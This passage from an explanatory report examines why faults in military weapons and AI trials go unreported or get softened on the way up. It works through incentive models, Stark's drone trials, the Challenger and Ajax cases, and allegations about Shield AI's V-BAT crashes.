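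Investors at the time valued the company at about 19 times its revenue. At that ratio, a $100 million shortfall in sales would lower the valuation by $1.9 billion, although investors actually more than doubled the valuation within months. The risk of such a loss gives the company a good reason to repair a dangerous fault before it injures anyone, but also a reason to keep quiet about a fault that has not injured anyone yet.

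Investors can also push founders into promises that are hard to keep. In Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, several investors said off the record that some backers were driving up valuations and encouraging founders to overpromise. A founder who has overpromised and then reports a fault has to explain it to the investors as well as to the army.

### A $10 million delay

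A company can save money by not reporting a fault, even when its silence costs society more overall. For example, reporting a fault might delay a firm's product and cost the firm $10 million. If the firm says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the fault will cause $200 million of harm, of which the firm would bear a quarter. The expected cost of silence is therefore $5 million for the firm and $20 million in total.

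The expected harm is 10% of $200 million, or $20 million. The firm bears $5 million of that, and everyone else bears the other $15 million. Counting everyone's costs, the firm should accept the $10 million delay to avoid the expected harm, but staying silent saves it $5 million on average.

| What changes | Cost to the firm of reporting | Expected cost to the firm of silence | Cheaper for the firm |
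|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $5 million | Silence |
| The firm bears 60% of any harm | $10 million | $12 million | Reporting |
| Government testers have a 50% chance of finding the fault before it does harm | $10 million | $7.5 million | Silence |
| The same, plus a $20 million penalty for having hidden it | $10 million | $17.5 million | Reporting |
| The customer pays $6 million for the report | $4 million | $5 million | Reporting |

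Liability changes the result once the firm bears more than half the harm. But a startup that would go bankrupt after losing $40 million has an expected loss of only $4 million, even if the contract makes it liable for all $200 million. Insurance could cover the difference, and the insurer would then have its own reason to ask about faults.

A higher chance of discovery is not enough by itself to make reporting a fault worthwhile. If government testers find the fault, the firm suffers the same $10 million delay as if it had reported it. If they don't, its expected loss is still $5 million. Without a penalty, staying silent therefore never costs more than reporting. With a $20 million penalty for concealment, reporting becomes cheaper once the chance of discovery is above 20%. The penalty should apply only to faults the firm knew about, because otherwise it would also discourage the firm from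 looking for them.

Paying for reports can be good value too. In the last row, the customer spends $6 million to remove $15 million of expected harm to other people. A firm could abuse the scheme by reporting trivial faults or leaving easy ones in for testers to find, so the customer would have to check each report and limit the payments. The customer could also extend the delivery deadline without charging the firm when it reports a serious fault promptly. This would require no government cash, but soldiers would have to wait longer for the system.

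Penalties for lateness have the opposite effect. *From DAS to WAS* (2025), the law firm Covington's analysis of the Pentagon's buying reforms, warns of "time-indexed penalties", which depend on how late a supplier is. If the delay in the example lasted eight weeks, with a penalty of $1 million a week, reporting the fault would cost the firm $18 million instead of $10 million.

The 10% figure is the weakest part of the example, because in a real trial it would be someone's opinion. If the true chance is 2%, the expected harm is $4 million and the delay isn't worth it for anyone. An engineer may sincerely estimate 10% and a sales manager 2%, but only the sales manager has an order that depends on the estimate.

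The firm may also bear less of the harm than the contract suggests if the customer needs it too much to hold it to account. One example, which doesn't involve AI, is an artillery shell factory near Dallas that the Army paid General Dynamics to build. According to ProPublica, the project cost $533 million and the company missed eight deadlines. The Pentagon's inspector general reported that the factory had not produced any usable shells. The Army halted two of the factory's three production lines in August 2025, but the General Dynamics unit responsible has since received $2.5 billion in contract awards.

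General Dynamics says it "met or exceeded requirements" and disputes ProPublica's account. The Army says it will recover money through discounts on production orders. When the Army sought more shells in 2022, General Dynamics was the only US producer of the metal bodies, so switching suppliers would have been difficult. The company has not publicly explained what went wrong, although in principle a supplier that doesn't fear losing the next contract can be open about its failures.

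### The case for speed

Delay can also lead to deaths, which the $10 million example leaves out. Brose told Congress that years of war games suggested the US would run out of critical munitions within the first week of a war with China. By one estimate, replacing the Stinger missiles that Ukraine fired in a few months would take two to three years, and even that required manufacturers to bring people out of retirement. He also blamed slow government testing for making weapons harder to produce. Anduril sells the cheaper, quicker alternative, but the shortage he describes would be a problem no matter which company filled it.

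In the example, suppose the delay would leave a brigade without drones, and officers would pay $15 million to avoid that. The delay would then cost $25 million in total, more than the $20 million of expected harm, so it would be better to deliver the faulty drones on time. The firm should still report the fault, so that the officers can make that comparison and the crews can try to work around it.

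The Pentagon's leaders have made a similar argument. In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth said the department must "increase acquisition risk to decrease operational risk" and would buy an "85% solution" and improve it later, according to Steptoe's *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process*. The Air Force colonel who defended the crash of General Atomics' jet used almost the same words about risk.

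In January 2026, Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo to senior officials and commanders. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him as writing that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here probably means how closely an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. The claim is too general to check, because imperfect alignment could mean a clumsy summary of a report or an attack on the wrong ship, and the risk of waiting depends on how soon a war is likely.

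The Pentagon later applied this reasoning to a planned Shield AI fighter that had just won a Pentagon award. Reuters asked whether the department was concerned that the fighter relied on technology from an earlier drone with a record of crashes. A spokesperson replied that risk was part of learning and that the department had a mandate to "embrace risk, break things, and deliver capabilities at speed and scale". That could be a reasonable answer if somebody has examined the crashes and decided that their causes won't recur in the fighter, but the spokesperson didn't say whether anyone had.

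The argument for speed also depends on honest test results, because a commander using an "85% solution" needs to know that it is 85%. If an army needs 100 hits and believes that 5% of its drones fail, it will launch about 105. If the true failure rate is 30%, it will get about 74 hits. An officer who knew the true rate could launch 143 and get the 100.

Quick delivery doesn't help much either if soldiers don't use the weapons. In 2024 the German company Helsing agreed to supply Ukraine with 4,000 strike drones, and it delivered about half of them as its HF-1 model. Kyiv Post, citing Bloomberg, reported that a German defence ministry presentation in November 2025 showed about 40% of the shipments were still in Ukraine's inventory. People in Ukraine had criticised the HF-1 as too expensive and ineffective, though there may be other reasons it stayed in storage. The parties were converting the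 contract to Helsing's newer HX-2. Ukrainian contacts told Resilience Media that soldiers have to choose between equipment they know works about 80% of the time and something new that might be better, and that people can die if it isn't.

### Officials with deadlines of their own

The government officials who receive a fault report may not want it either. A programme manager has to defend the programme's budget every year, and a late test gives others a reason to move some of the money to another programme. The manager may also have promised a general that the drone would be ready by spring, and a fault reported in February would force the manager to break that promise. A company that understands this may wait to report the fault until it can announce a fix at the same time.

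The Pentagon's AI strategy has made the schedule more demanding for its seven priority projects. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), project leaders have to demonstrate progress every month to two of the department's most senior officials, with the first demonstrations due in July 2026. Monthly reviews can reveal problems quickly if officials ask to see them, but a team with a broken function can choose to demonstrate one that works. Officials could then see a success every month without being told anything false.

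Hegseth also told the department's AI office to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" and report on them at least monthly. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers to several activities, including "test and evaluation", now count as operational risks. He may have meant obstacles that delay testing, or that testing itself was an obstacle. The acquisition strategy is similarly ambiguous. It promises more money for test ranges and more testers, but fewer managers to oversee testing. It also calls for the middle tier of acquisition to move even faster with less reporting.

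Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the department measures success by how quickly it adopts technology, not by whether the technology is reliable. This is a critic's view. Measuring speed is sensible if somebody also measures reliability and gives it equal weight. Otherwise, a manager who spends two months fixing a serious fault will look worse than one who fields the system with the fault.

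Programme offices also have wide freedom to decide what a company must report. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's guidance on AI is scattered across supplementary documents, so offices rely on inconsistent local interpretations. If retraining makes a model worse at recognising trucks, one office's contract may require the company to report the decline, while another's may not mention it.

Demonstrations for officials easily become sales events, because the people watching might place an order. A company that wants the order will fly its drone on a clear morning with its best pilot, even though heavy rain and a tired operator would be better for finding faults. The military hosts may also want a success. A source told Resilience Media that the organisers of a British Army drone exercise in Kenya in October 2025 partly intended it to persuade sceptical decision makers to use more drones.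 A crash would have made those decision makers harder to persuade.

### Virtus in Kenya and Germany

Stark, a Berlin startup founded in 2024, brought four of its Virtus drones to the Haraka Storm exercise. Virtus is a loitering munition, which circles until an operator authorises an attack, then dives into the target and explodes. Stark launched two of the drones, and both missed.

The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, reported that Virtus had also failed twice days earlier, in a trial by the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. Three people who watched said that one drone veered off course, its battery caught fire and the wreckage fell in a wood. Two people also said that in Kenya Stark was willing to risk only two of the four drones and would not let soldiers operate them. A test for finding faults would have used all four and had soldiers fly some of them, though Stark's caution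 is understandable at a sales event.

The battery fires suggest a hardware fault, although reports differ on whether the one in Kenya started in the air or on impact. Nobody has publicly explained the misses. The guidance software, a sensor, a control surface or the operator could have caused them, so it is too early to call them failures of AI.

Helsing's HX-2 did much better in the same period, but accounts of its results conflict. The Jerusalem Post reports 17 hits in Kenya and five in Germany, while United24 Media reports 17 hits from 17 launches at Munster, in Germany. Even small samples can be informative when the results are this lopsided. If the launches were independent and equally difficult, four misses out of four would rule out a hit rate above about 53% at the 95% confidence level, and 17 hits out of 17 would rule out one below about 84%.

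Stark stood to lose a contract worth about €300 million, for which Germany had provisionally chosen it, subject to more trials and parliament's approval. Stark's chief executive, Uwe Horstmann, is also a partner at one of its investors. He had told the broadcaster NTV that, according to feedback, Virtus was among "the absolute top performers". It is unclear whether he said this before or after the misses.

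Stark told the Financial Times in writing that it had crashed "a hundred times" and that this was how it developed its products. Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the trials would not affect existing contracts. Some of Stark's competitors defended it to Resilience Media, partly because a scandal could hurt all of them. One person close to the British defence ministry said that a large contractor might have had the same failures inside its own test centre, where nobody would have seen them. If the press punishes only the failures that customers watch, companies have a reason to do their riskiest tests in private.

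Weeks later, General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier, publicly cited a hit rate above 90% in later trials, and the Bundeswehr said that every participating manufacturer had scored direct hits. Stark may well have fixed the problem by then. But a combined rate could hide one company's poor result, and the reports of Breuer's remark give no separate figure for Virtus.

In February 2026, parliament's budget committee approved contracts of €268 million each for Stark and Helsing, according to C4ISRNet's *Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026). Further purchases depend on the drones' technical maturity and lawmakers' approval. Defence Industry Europe's *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement* reports that the wider plan had been projected to reach €4.4 billion. The committee capped it at €1 billion per supplier and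 told the ministry to report back before buying more. DW (2026) described the approved scheme as scaled down. None of these reports attributes the cap to Stark's misses, and lawmakers may have had other reasons.

Buying in stages gives Stark a good reason to find faults early, because it could lose the larger orders if something fails after the first deliveries. By September 2026 the company had a framework contract for €2.9 billion, of which parliament had cleared €1 billion, and was about to deliver a first batch worth €275 million (cash.ch's *Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr*). But Stark also has a reason to look good whenever the next decision is due. The Bundeswehr makes this harder by running key parts of the trials at its own test centre in Meppen, where the company can't simply leave out a bad flight.

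Virtus and the HX-2 both passed tests with live warheads in 2026. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) dates the trials to the week of 9 November, but *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (hartpunkt, 2026) puts the Virtus tests in late August and only the HX-2 tests in November. The tests covered the final approach and the warhead's effect, and neither drone had completed full qualification. The procurement office didn't disclose how many drones the army fired or how many hit, so the four leaked misses appear to be the only Virtus results with a public count.

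## Why warnings weaken on the way to decision makers

An honest fault report can lose most of its force before it reaches anyone with the power to stop a trial. Suppose an autonomous boat turns left once in 50 runs when it should go straight. The engineer writes that the cause is unknown and that the boat could hit somebody in a crowded harbour. The team leader summarises this as "an intermittent steering fault, under investigation". The programme manager lists it on a monthly slide as "one open steering issue, controls in place", and the official who approves the next trial hears that there is no reason to delay it. Each writer could defend their wording, but the official never learns that the boat might hit somebody.

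Warnings weaken partly because people are reluctant to pass on bad news. A team leader may not want to look negative in front of a manager, even if no money depends on the answer. Small losses at each step also add up. If a warning passes through four people, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on with its doubts intact, those doubts reach the decision maker only about 41% of the time.

Summarising can also weaken a warning, even when nobody is reluctant to pass it on. A manager reporting 60 open faults has room for about a line on each, and "cause unknown, possibly dangerous" is harder to rate as red, amber or green than "under investigation".

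A warning also weakens when managers reverse the burden of proof. Suppose the boat may operate near people only if it turns the wrong way in fewer than 1% of runs. One wrong turn in 50 runs is too little evidence to show whether the boat meets that limit. On that evidence, the trial waits if the team has to prove that the boat is safe, but goes ahead if the engineer has to prove that it is dangerous.

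The slowest of these changes is normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept an abnormal result as normal because it has not yet caused harm. The first wrong turn leads to an investigation, but by the tenth the crew may be used to it, and a new engineer who objects has to argue against ten harmless precedents.

### Why people keep quiet

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser reported that people asked to relay a message passed on good news more readily than bad news, even though they weren't responsible for either. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

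In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin studied the same reluctance in the workplace. They interviewed 40 employees, of whom 34 (85%) said they had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Employees could give more than one reason. The most common, which 30% gave, was fear of being seen as negative, for instance as a complainer. Of the 40 employees, 27.5% worried about damaging a relationship, 25% thought speaking up would do no good, and 22.5% feared punishment.

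An engineer who has reported three faults and seen nothing happen has a good reason not to report a fourth. If weapons engineers respond this way, managers would hear about fewer faults than their engineers know of, even in a company that never punishes anyone for reporting one.

The 85% figure shouldn't be applied to test ranges, however. It comes from a small group describing their own behaviour, and it counts someone who kept quiet once in ten years the same as someone who never speaks up. The study also didn't measure how many concerns those people did raise. A weapons trial has safety officers, formal duties to report and, normally, a rule that anyone can stop a run. These could make silence less common than in an office, although a strict military hierarchy and secrecy rules, where they exist, could make it more common.

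### Experiments on near misses

People are also less likely to raise the alarm about a near miss if they see it as a success. Dillon and Tinsley tested this with students and with NASA employees and contractors in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008). They and Peter Madsen later described the experiments in the Harvard Business Review article *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011).

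Participants read about a fictional manager, Chris, who was in charge of launching an uncrewed spacecraft. Under time pressure, Chris skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft could still send its data because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed.

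Chris, the fictional manager, made the same decisions in every version of the mission. Participants still rated the Chris who got lucky about as highly as the Chris whose mission had no problem, and rated both significantly differently from the Chris whose mission failed. A real manager rated that way after a lucky outcome would have little reason to change anything before the next launch.

In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants controlling an imaginary Mars rover whether to drive on with a severe storm forecast. Participants knew that such a storm had a 40% chance of causing catastrophic wheel failure. One group also read about near misses, in which the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups still put the chance of failure at 40%, so the earlier luck seems to have made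 the same risk feel more acceptable.

Taking comfort from past survival is sometimes reasonable. If engineers think the risk per storm is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, and the rover survives three storms, the chance that the lower figure is right rises from 50% to about 77%. But the participants already knew the risk was 40%, so surviving a few storms gave them no reason to find it more acceptable.

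The NASA staff judged Chris much as the students did, which suggests that professional experience isn't reliable protection. Still, nobody in these experiments lost a real spacecraft or had to face an injured colleague. A test team can also inspect the vehicle after a near miss, run simulations and spend a week debating the result. Luck probably makes people bolder in weapons trials too, but the gap may not be the same as the one between 75% and 13% in these experiments.

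### Challenger

The best-known case of normalisation of deviance is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one.

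The engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the ring had enough margin and that a second ring would back it up, and the shuttle kept flying. They reached similar conclusions about further damage on later flights. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could kill people.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's Challenger launch was unusually cold. Thiokol's engineers expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C). The coldest rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had the worst leak of hot gas past a ring. In a conference call, Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

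NASA's booster managers challenged the reasoning because gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and Thiokol couldn't say at what temperature the seal would fail. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about half an hour.

Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued once more against launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said it was time for a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

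Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that engineers had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. They couldn't, because nobody had ever flown the boosters in such cold weather.

Their evidence was stronger than it looked that night, however. They concentrated on flights with damage and never set them against the undamaged flights. The records of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered show what that comparison would have revealed:

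| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 66°F (19°C) | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 0.4% chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. These numbers would have been a much better answer to the point about the 75°F flight, though they don't prove that a seal would fail at 29°F.

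The NASA officials with the final say over the launch never heard that Thiokol had first advised against it. The commission concluded that these officials probably would not have launched if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers who approved the launch had mostly followed NASA's rules, though she had started out suspecting misconduct. Year after year, engineers and managers had formally examined the O-ring damage and accepted it, and each acceptance became the starting point for the next. Some of the engineers who objected the night before the launch had taken part in those earlier decisions. On her account, the engineers' fear of the cold carried little weight because NASA expected numbers and they couldn't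 put a number on it.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the launch recommendation. In his memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), he holds individual managers much more responsible than Vaughan does.

Vaughan's account is the better explanation of the years before the accident, when dozens of people accepted the damage and few had anything to gain from a disaster. It is less convincing about the half-hour in Utah, when Thiokol's managers changed the recommendation without new test results and while their own engineers still opposed the launch. The managers may sincerely have believed that the crew would be safe, but following routine procedures doesn't fully excuse overruling the people who understood the joint best.

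### Ajax

Ajax is a family of six types of armoured vehicle that General Dynamics' British subsidiary builds for the British Army. Most of the warnings about it came from the contractor's customer, and they took years to reach decision makers. The faults were mechanical and electrical, in parts such as the tracks, engine mountings, cabling and crews' headsets. The National Audit Office (2022), which audits the government for Parliament, reported that the Army missed its July 2020 target for having its first usable vehicles, and then a revised target of June 2021.

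The Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021) reports that in December 2018 Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's buying agency, warned of high vibration and called for a "design upgrade" in the longer term. Until the upgrade, crews were to use a calculator from General Dynamics to work out how long they could safely ride. The review found no evidence that anyone installed an engineering fix while soldiers were riding in the vehicles, so the calculator, intended as a temporary measure, became the main one.

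The calculator relied on little data, mostly from the company, and left out some sources of noise and vibration. In late 2019, soldiers from the Army's armoured trials unit began longer runs, and vibration exceeded the limit on each of the first three days. The unit asked for instruments in every vehicle. General Dynamics acknowledged in December that it needed to measure the real levels, but the review found no evidence that the company installed the instruments.

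In January 2020, the government's defence laboratory, Dstl, warned the buying agency that the calculator might be giving figures that were too low. In February, the commanding officer of the trials unit advised against starting the next trials and called it "unethical" to rely on the company's unverified data, but the trials began on 9 March.

This case was more complicated than superiors overruling a commander. Before the trials began, the unit had accepted controls that included letting crews stop if they felt symptoms. The commander had raised his objection through the ordinary chain of command instead of the separate formal route for risks to life. His letter went to the Army's capability directorate, but its head, who was next on the formal route, told the reviewers he first heard of the problems in September. According to the Ministry of Defence review, the buying agency's advice to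 the Army did not accurately reflect what Dstl and other experts had said.

An outside warning was no more effective. In May 2020 the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's safety regulator, produced a report, "Serious Safety Concerns with AJAX", and retracted it three days later, citing the quality of its evidence and a lack of consultation. Those criticisms may have been fair, but a minister told the Commons that neither the authority nor the buying agency's project team pursued the report (Hansard, 2021). The obvious next step would have been to correct the evidence and raise the concerns again.

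In July 2020, five soldiers went to the medical centre with possible vibration symptoms, and in August three more went with possible hearing loss. In September, a naval medical institute suggested cutting the maximum speed from 30 to 20 kilometres an hour, but nobody lowered it. The Army postponed the next set of trials that month, while another regiment kept training in Ajax vehicles until 6 November. Three days later the buying agency banned all driving, and the minister responsible for defence procurement heard about the noise, apparently for the first time. Officials described the problems to him as "late discovery events", although the first safety notice was almost two years old.

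Noise levels in the vehicles reached about 117 decibels, while the legal limit at a worker's ear is 87, averaged over an eight-hour day. Noise 30 decibels above the limit carries a thousand times as much sound energy, so a crew member without protection would reach the daily limit in about 29 seconds. The crews' safety therefore depended on their headsets, which the ministry did not class as protective equipment.

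One reason senior people didn't see a pattern is that the reports were in several places:

| Record | Period | Noise and vibration reports |
|---|---|---|
| The trials unit's own spreadsheet | June 2020 to June 2021 | 75 events with symptoms or potential injury |
| General Dynamics' failure reporting system | December 2018 to May 2021 | 23 from the Army's trials, none from company crews |
| The Army's incident reporting cell | Up to November 2020 | 12 incidents, involving 9 people |
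| Minutes of the joint safety panel | December 2019 to March 2020 | No injuries |

The records cover different periods, so the table doesn't show what share of the events is missing from each one. But an official who read only the panel's minutes would have learned about twisted ankles and trapped fingers and nothing about hearing or vibration injuries.

General Dynamics insisted that its own crews had not experienced the problems. That could be true, since the trials unit had switched from the company's headsets to the Army's, and company crews may have driven differently. Faced with conflicting accounts, the agency and the Army kept asking for more data while the driving continued. The Ministry of Defence review concluded that they already had enough evidence to stop. It also blamed a tacit belief that soldiers should put up with such problems.

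By December 2021, the ministry had identified 310 people exposed to the noise and vibration. Seventeen were still under specialist care, and 11 had been advised to limit their noise exposure long term, though seven of those 11 had hearing problems before the exposure. Four had left the forces, some for reasons that included hearing loss. The review could not establish that Ajax had caused any of the hearing loss.

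### Ajax after the first inquiries

Clive Sheldon, a senior lawyer, reviewed the ministry's handling of the Ajax programme and in 2023 criticised officials for treating the 2020 deadline as "immovable", according to European Security & Defence's *UK MoD publishes lessons learned from Ajax programme* (2023). He also found that the buying agency often failed to resolve Dstl's concerns to the scientists' satisfaction. Civil Service World's *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review* reports that the ministry responded by letting Dstl take such concerns to its chief scientific adviser. According to a minister quoted by Forces News, Sheldon found no misconduct and did not find that anyone had misled ministers or Parliament.

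In November 2025, when Ajax's noise and vibration problems were supposed to be over, the ministry was about to declare the first vehicles ready for operations. The day before the declaration, the minister, Luke Pollard, took the unusual step of asking several of the most senior people in the Army and the ministry whether Ajax was safe, according to *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026). UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures* reports that senior personnel told him the vehicle was "demonstrably safe".

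Just over a week after the declaration, the Army took Ajax on Titan Storm, an exercise on Salisbury Plain. It stopped the exercise after eight days because soldiers were reporting symptoms of noise and vibration injuries. The first count was 35 soldiers, but investigators later found that two of those cases were unrelated to Ajax.

A ministerial review in January 2026 found that the papers sent to ministers left out part of what officials knew about the overall safety risk. In Civil Service World's *'Angry is an understatement'*, Pollard says that people had been raising issues but nobody had taken them to a high enough level. He removed the official in charge of the programme.

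Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that Army investigators had found no single cause of the symptoms. *Ajax the show must go on*, an article in the Army's magazine, *Soldier*, lists track tension, loose or missing bolts, cold, air quality and differences in training among the contributing factors. Most of the symptoms were temporary, and everyone had returned to normal duties. Because several factors contributed, it is uncertain how much of the illness better reporting would have prevented, but the minister should have known about the risks before he made the declaration.

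Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's major projects authority, published a further independent review on 30 November 2026. He found that the vehicles had been well short of the quality needed for operations. LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* quotes his finding that "concerns raised by staff were often disregarded". Nation.Cymru's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* reports that some soldiers felt the Army had used them as "crash test dummies".

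Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers, and cited optimism and poor communication instead, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). He saw many of the failings that Sheldon had described, even though the programme's leaders had all changed, and concluded that the causes were cultural and systemic. That is a reasonable inference, but the new leaders had also inherited the same vehicle, the same contractor and the same pressure to finally put the vehicle into service.

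The Army is keeping Ajax, and the ministry has added £2.2 billion to the programme's budget. Most of that pays for maintenance and support that the ministry says it had always planned, so the increase is not simply the result of ignoring warnings. General Dynamics now has to report to Pollard's office every 30 days on its work to improve quality.

### Where the warnings were lost

Thiokol warned NASA clearly and in writing. Thiokol's own managers then withdrew the warning under pressure from NASA, and NASA's booster managers didn't mention it to their superiors. This all happened in one night, and a single phone call to the right official might have saved the crew.

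Warnings about Ajax failed at several points, so no single phone call would have solved the problem. Soldiers left reports in a spreadsheet, an objection went up the wrong route, the buying agency softened the scientists' advice, and papers for ministers omitted known risks. Sheldon's changes gave scientists a new way to reach the most senior people, but in 2025 the minister asked those people directly and still got the wrong answer. Measuring the noise and vibration properly in 2019 would probably have helped more than adding another reporting route.

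The contractors also played nearly opposite roles. Thiokol's engineers wanted to stop and the customer questioned their evidence, while in the Ajax trials the customer's soldiers wanted to stop and the contractor's figures reassured their superiors. In both programmes, people could rely on incomplete data to argue for continuing but had to supply more to argue for stopping.

Nobody can tell from these two cases how often warnings get lost in trials of military AI, or even in weapons trials generally. Both became famous because the warnings failed. A programme that stopped a trial after one engineer's email, fixed the fault and carried on would not have had a public inquiry.

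An engineer can measure the temperature of a joint or the vibration of a seat, but a fault in a trained model may appear once in 50 runs with no known cause, which makes a warning about it easier to dismiss. However, an autonomous vehicle may record far more about its own behaviour than an Ajax did, and an automatic log doesn't depend on a tired soldier filling in a form. Somebody still has to read the log, because an uncrewed boat has no crew whose injuries could reveal a fault.

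## Alleged concealment, retaliation and the law

Nobody has shown that the people who weakened the warnings about Challenger and Ajax set out to deceive anyone. A former manager at Shield AI alleges something more serious, that the company altered reports of its drones' crashes and used the altered versions to win military contracts. Shield AI says the claims lack merit, and no court is known to have ruled on them.

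### Two hand injuries

The drone is the V-BAT, a 12.5-foot reconnaissance aircraft that takes off and lands vertically and costs about $1 million. Shield AI acquired the design in 2021 when it bought a smaller company, Martin UAV.

In April 2024, a V-BAT's propeller injured a US sailor during a Navy demonstration. DroneXL (2026), a trade website, reports that he was helping with a landing and that the blades partly severed three of his fingers. Live in the Future, a website of unknown reliability, adds that he grabbed at the drone because it was tipping over, and that the Navy's investigation faulted how Shield AI's preflight briefing covered emergencies. If so, the company shared responsibility for the procedure that failed, but the Navy's own report would be much better evidence.

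Shield AI then fitted new landing gear, put warning stickers near the propeller and changed the drone so that it could launch and land without a person's help. Its chief financial officer told CFO Dive that it had also passed two government safety audits.

On 12 May 2026, a V-BAT propeller caught the hand of a Romanian naval official during a training exercise on a boat off Texas. Romania's defence ministry confirmed to Reuters that the propeller severed two of her fingers and fractured a third. Shield AI blamed "a violation of established safety procedures, not ... a product defect", without naming the violation. The ministry was still investigating and said it was too early to judge fault.

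The company's explanation may be correct, but it doesn't explain why her hand was within reach of a propeller on a drone that no longer needed help to launch or land. Stickers also rank near the bottom of the Pentagon's order of preference for fixing hazards. A sensor that stopped the motor when somebody came close would rank higher, though it might not be practical on an aircraft that needs its propeller to stay upright. Nothing public suggests that AI played a part in either injury.

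### More than 50 crashes, or 10 mishaps

Two people told Reuters that crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet within 18 months, or about three a month. Shield AI did not comment on the figure, but said that its customers had experienced only 10 "operational mishaps" since the upgraded model entered service in early 2025, and that such mishaps were common for this kind of drone.

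| | More than 50 | 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose aircraft | Shield AI's own fleet of about 200 | Customers' aircraft, number not disclosed |
| What counts | An aircraft destroyed in a crash | An "operational mishap", which the company did not define |
| Activity | Testing or training | Customers' use of the drone |
| Period | 18 months up to June 2026 | Early 2025 to June 2026 |
| Who says so | Two anonymous people | The company |

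Both figures can be true because they cover different aircraft and different events. Without the flying hours, neither gives a crash rate, so the low number doesn't show that customers' drones are safer than the company's.

The company said that V-BATs had flown a total of 18,000 hours since 2019. If that total includes its own fleet's hours, the fleet lost an aircraft at least once every 360 hours on average, and probably much more often, because customers and older models flew some of those hours.

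A high loss rate in tests can be reasonable if engineers are trying risky changes and learning from the crashes. It is harder to justify in training, where crews fly roughly as a customer would. The two sources' figure combines testing and training, so separate figures for each would be more useful than either headline number.

DroneXL calls the gap between the two counts "the whole story", because a company can define a customer mishap so narrowly that it excludes every mishap on its own test range. This is a fair warning to buyers, but the gap alone doesn't prove concealment, since a company asked about its customers may honestly report only their experience. The honest course would be to give buyers both counts and the hours each one covers.

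Shield AI has also cited its drones' availability, a measure that crashes barely affect. Its finance chief told CFO Dive in 2025 that drones on deployments run by the company had been "fully mission capable" 98.6% of the time. If a site keeps four drones ready for 100 days, and one is wrecked in a crash and replaced two days later, the site loses two of its 400 drone-days. Its availability is still 99.5%, although it has lost a quarter of its original drones.

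There is independent evidence of some of the crashes. Reuters saw two videos of a V-BAT crash-landing on a runway at a NATO-led event in Portugal in September 2025. In February 2026, Shield AI announced that it was pausing flights for several weeks to find the causes of a run of crashes. One of those crashes had started a grass fire in Texas that burned more than 40 acres, according to fire records, emergency crews and two people familiar with the matter.

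Pausing to look for the causes was the right response. But the company doesn't appear to have published what it found, so outsiders can't tell whether the crashes had one cause or many, or whether software was involved.

### The Cessna test

In July 2025, Shield AI was testing a function meant to let a V-BAT drone detect and avoid other aircraft. Two employees flew a small Cessna near the drone, with the young son of one of them also on board. The drone failed to detect the plane, and the employees had to steer away to avoid a possible collision, two people with knowledge of the test told Reuters.

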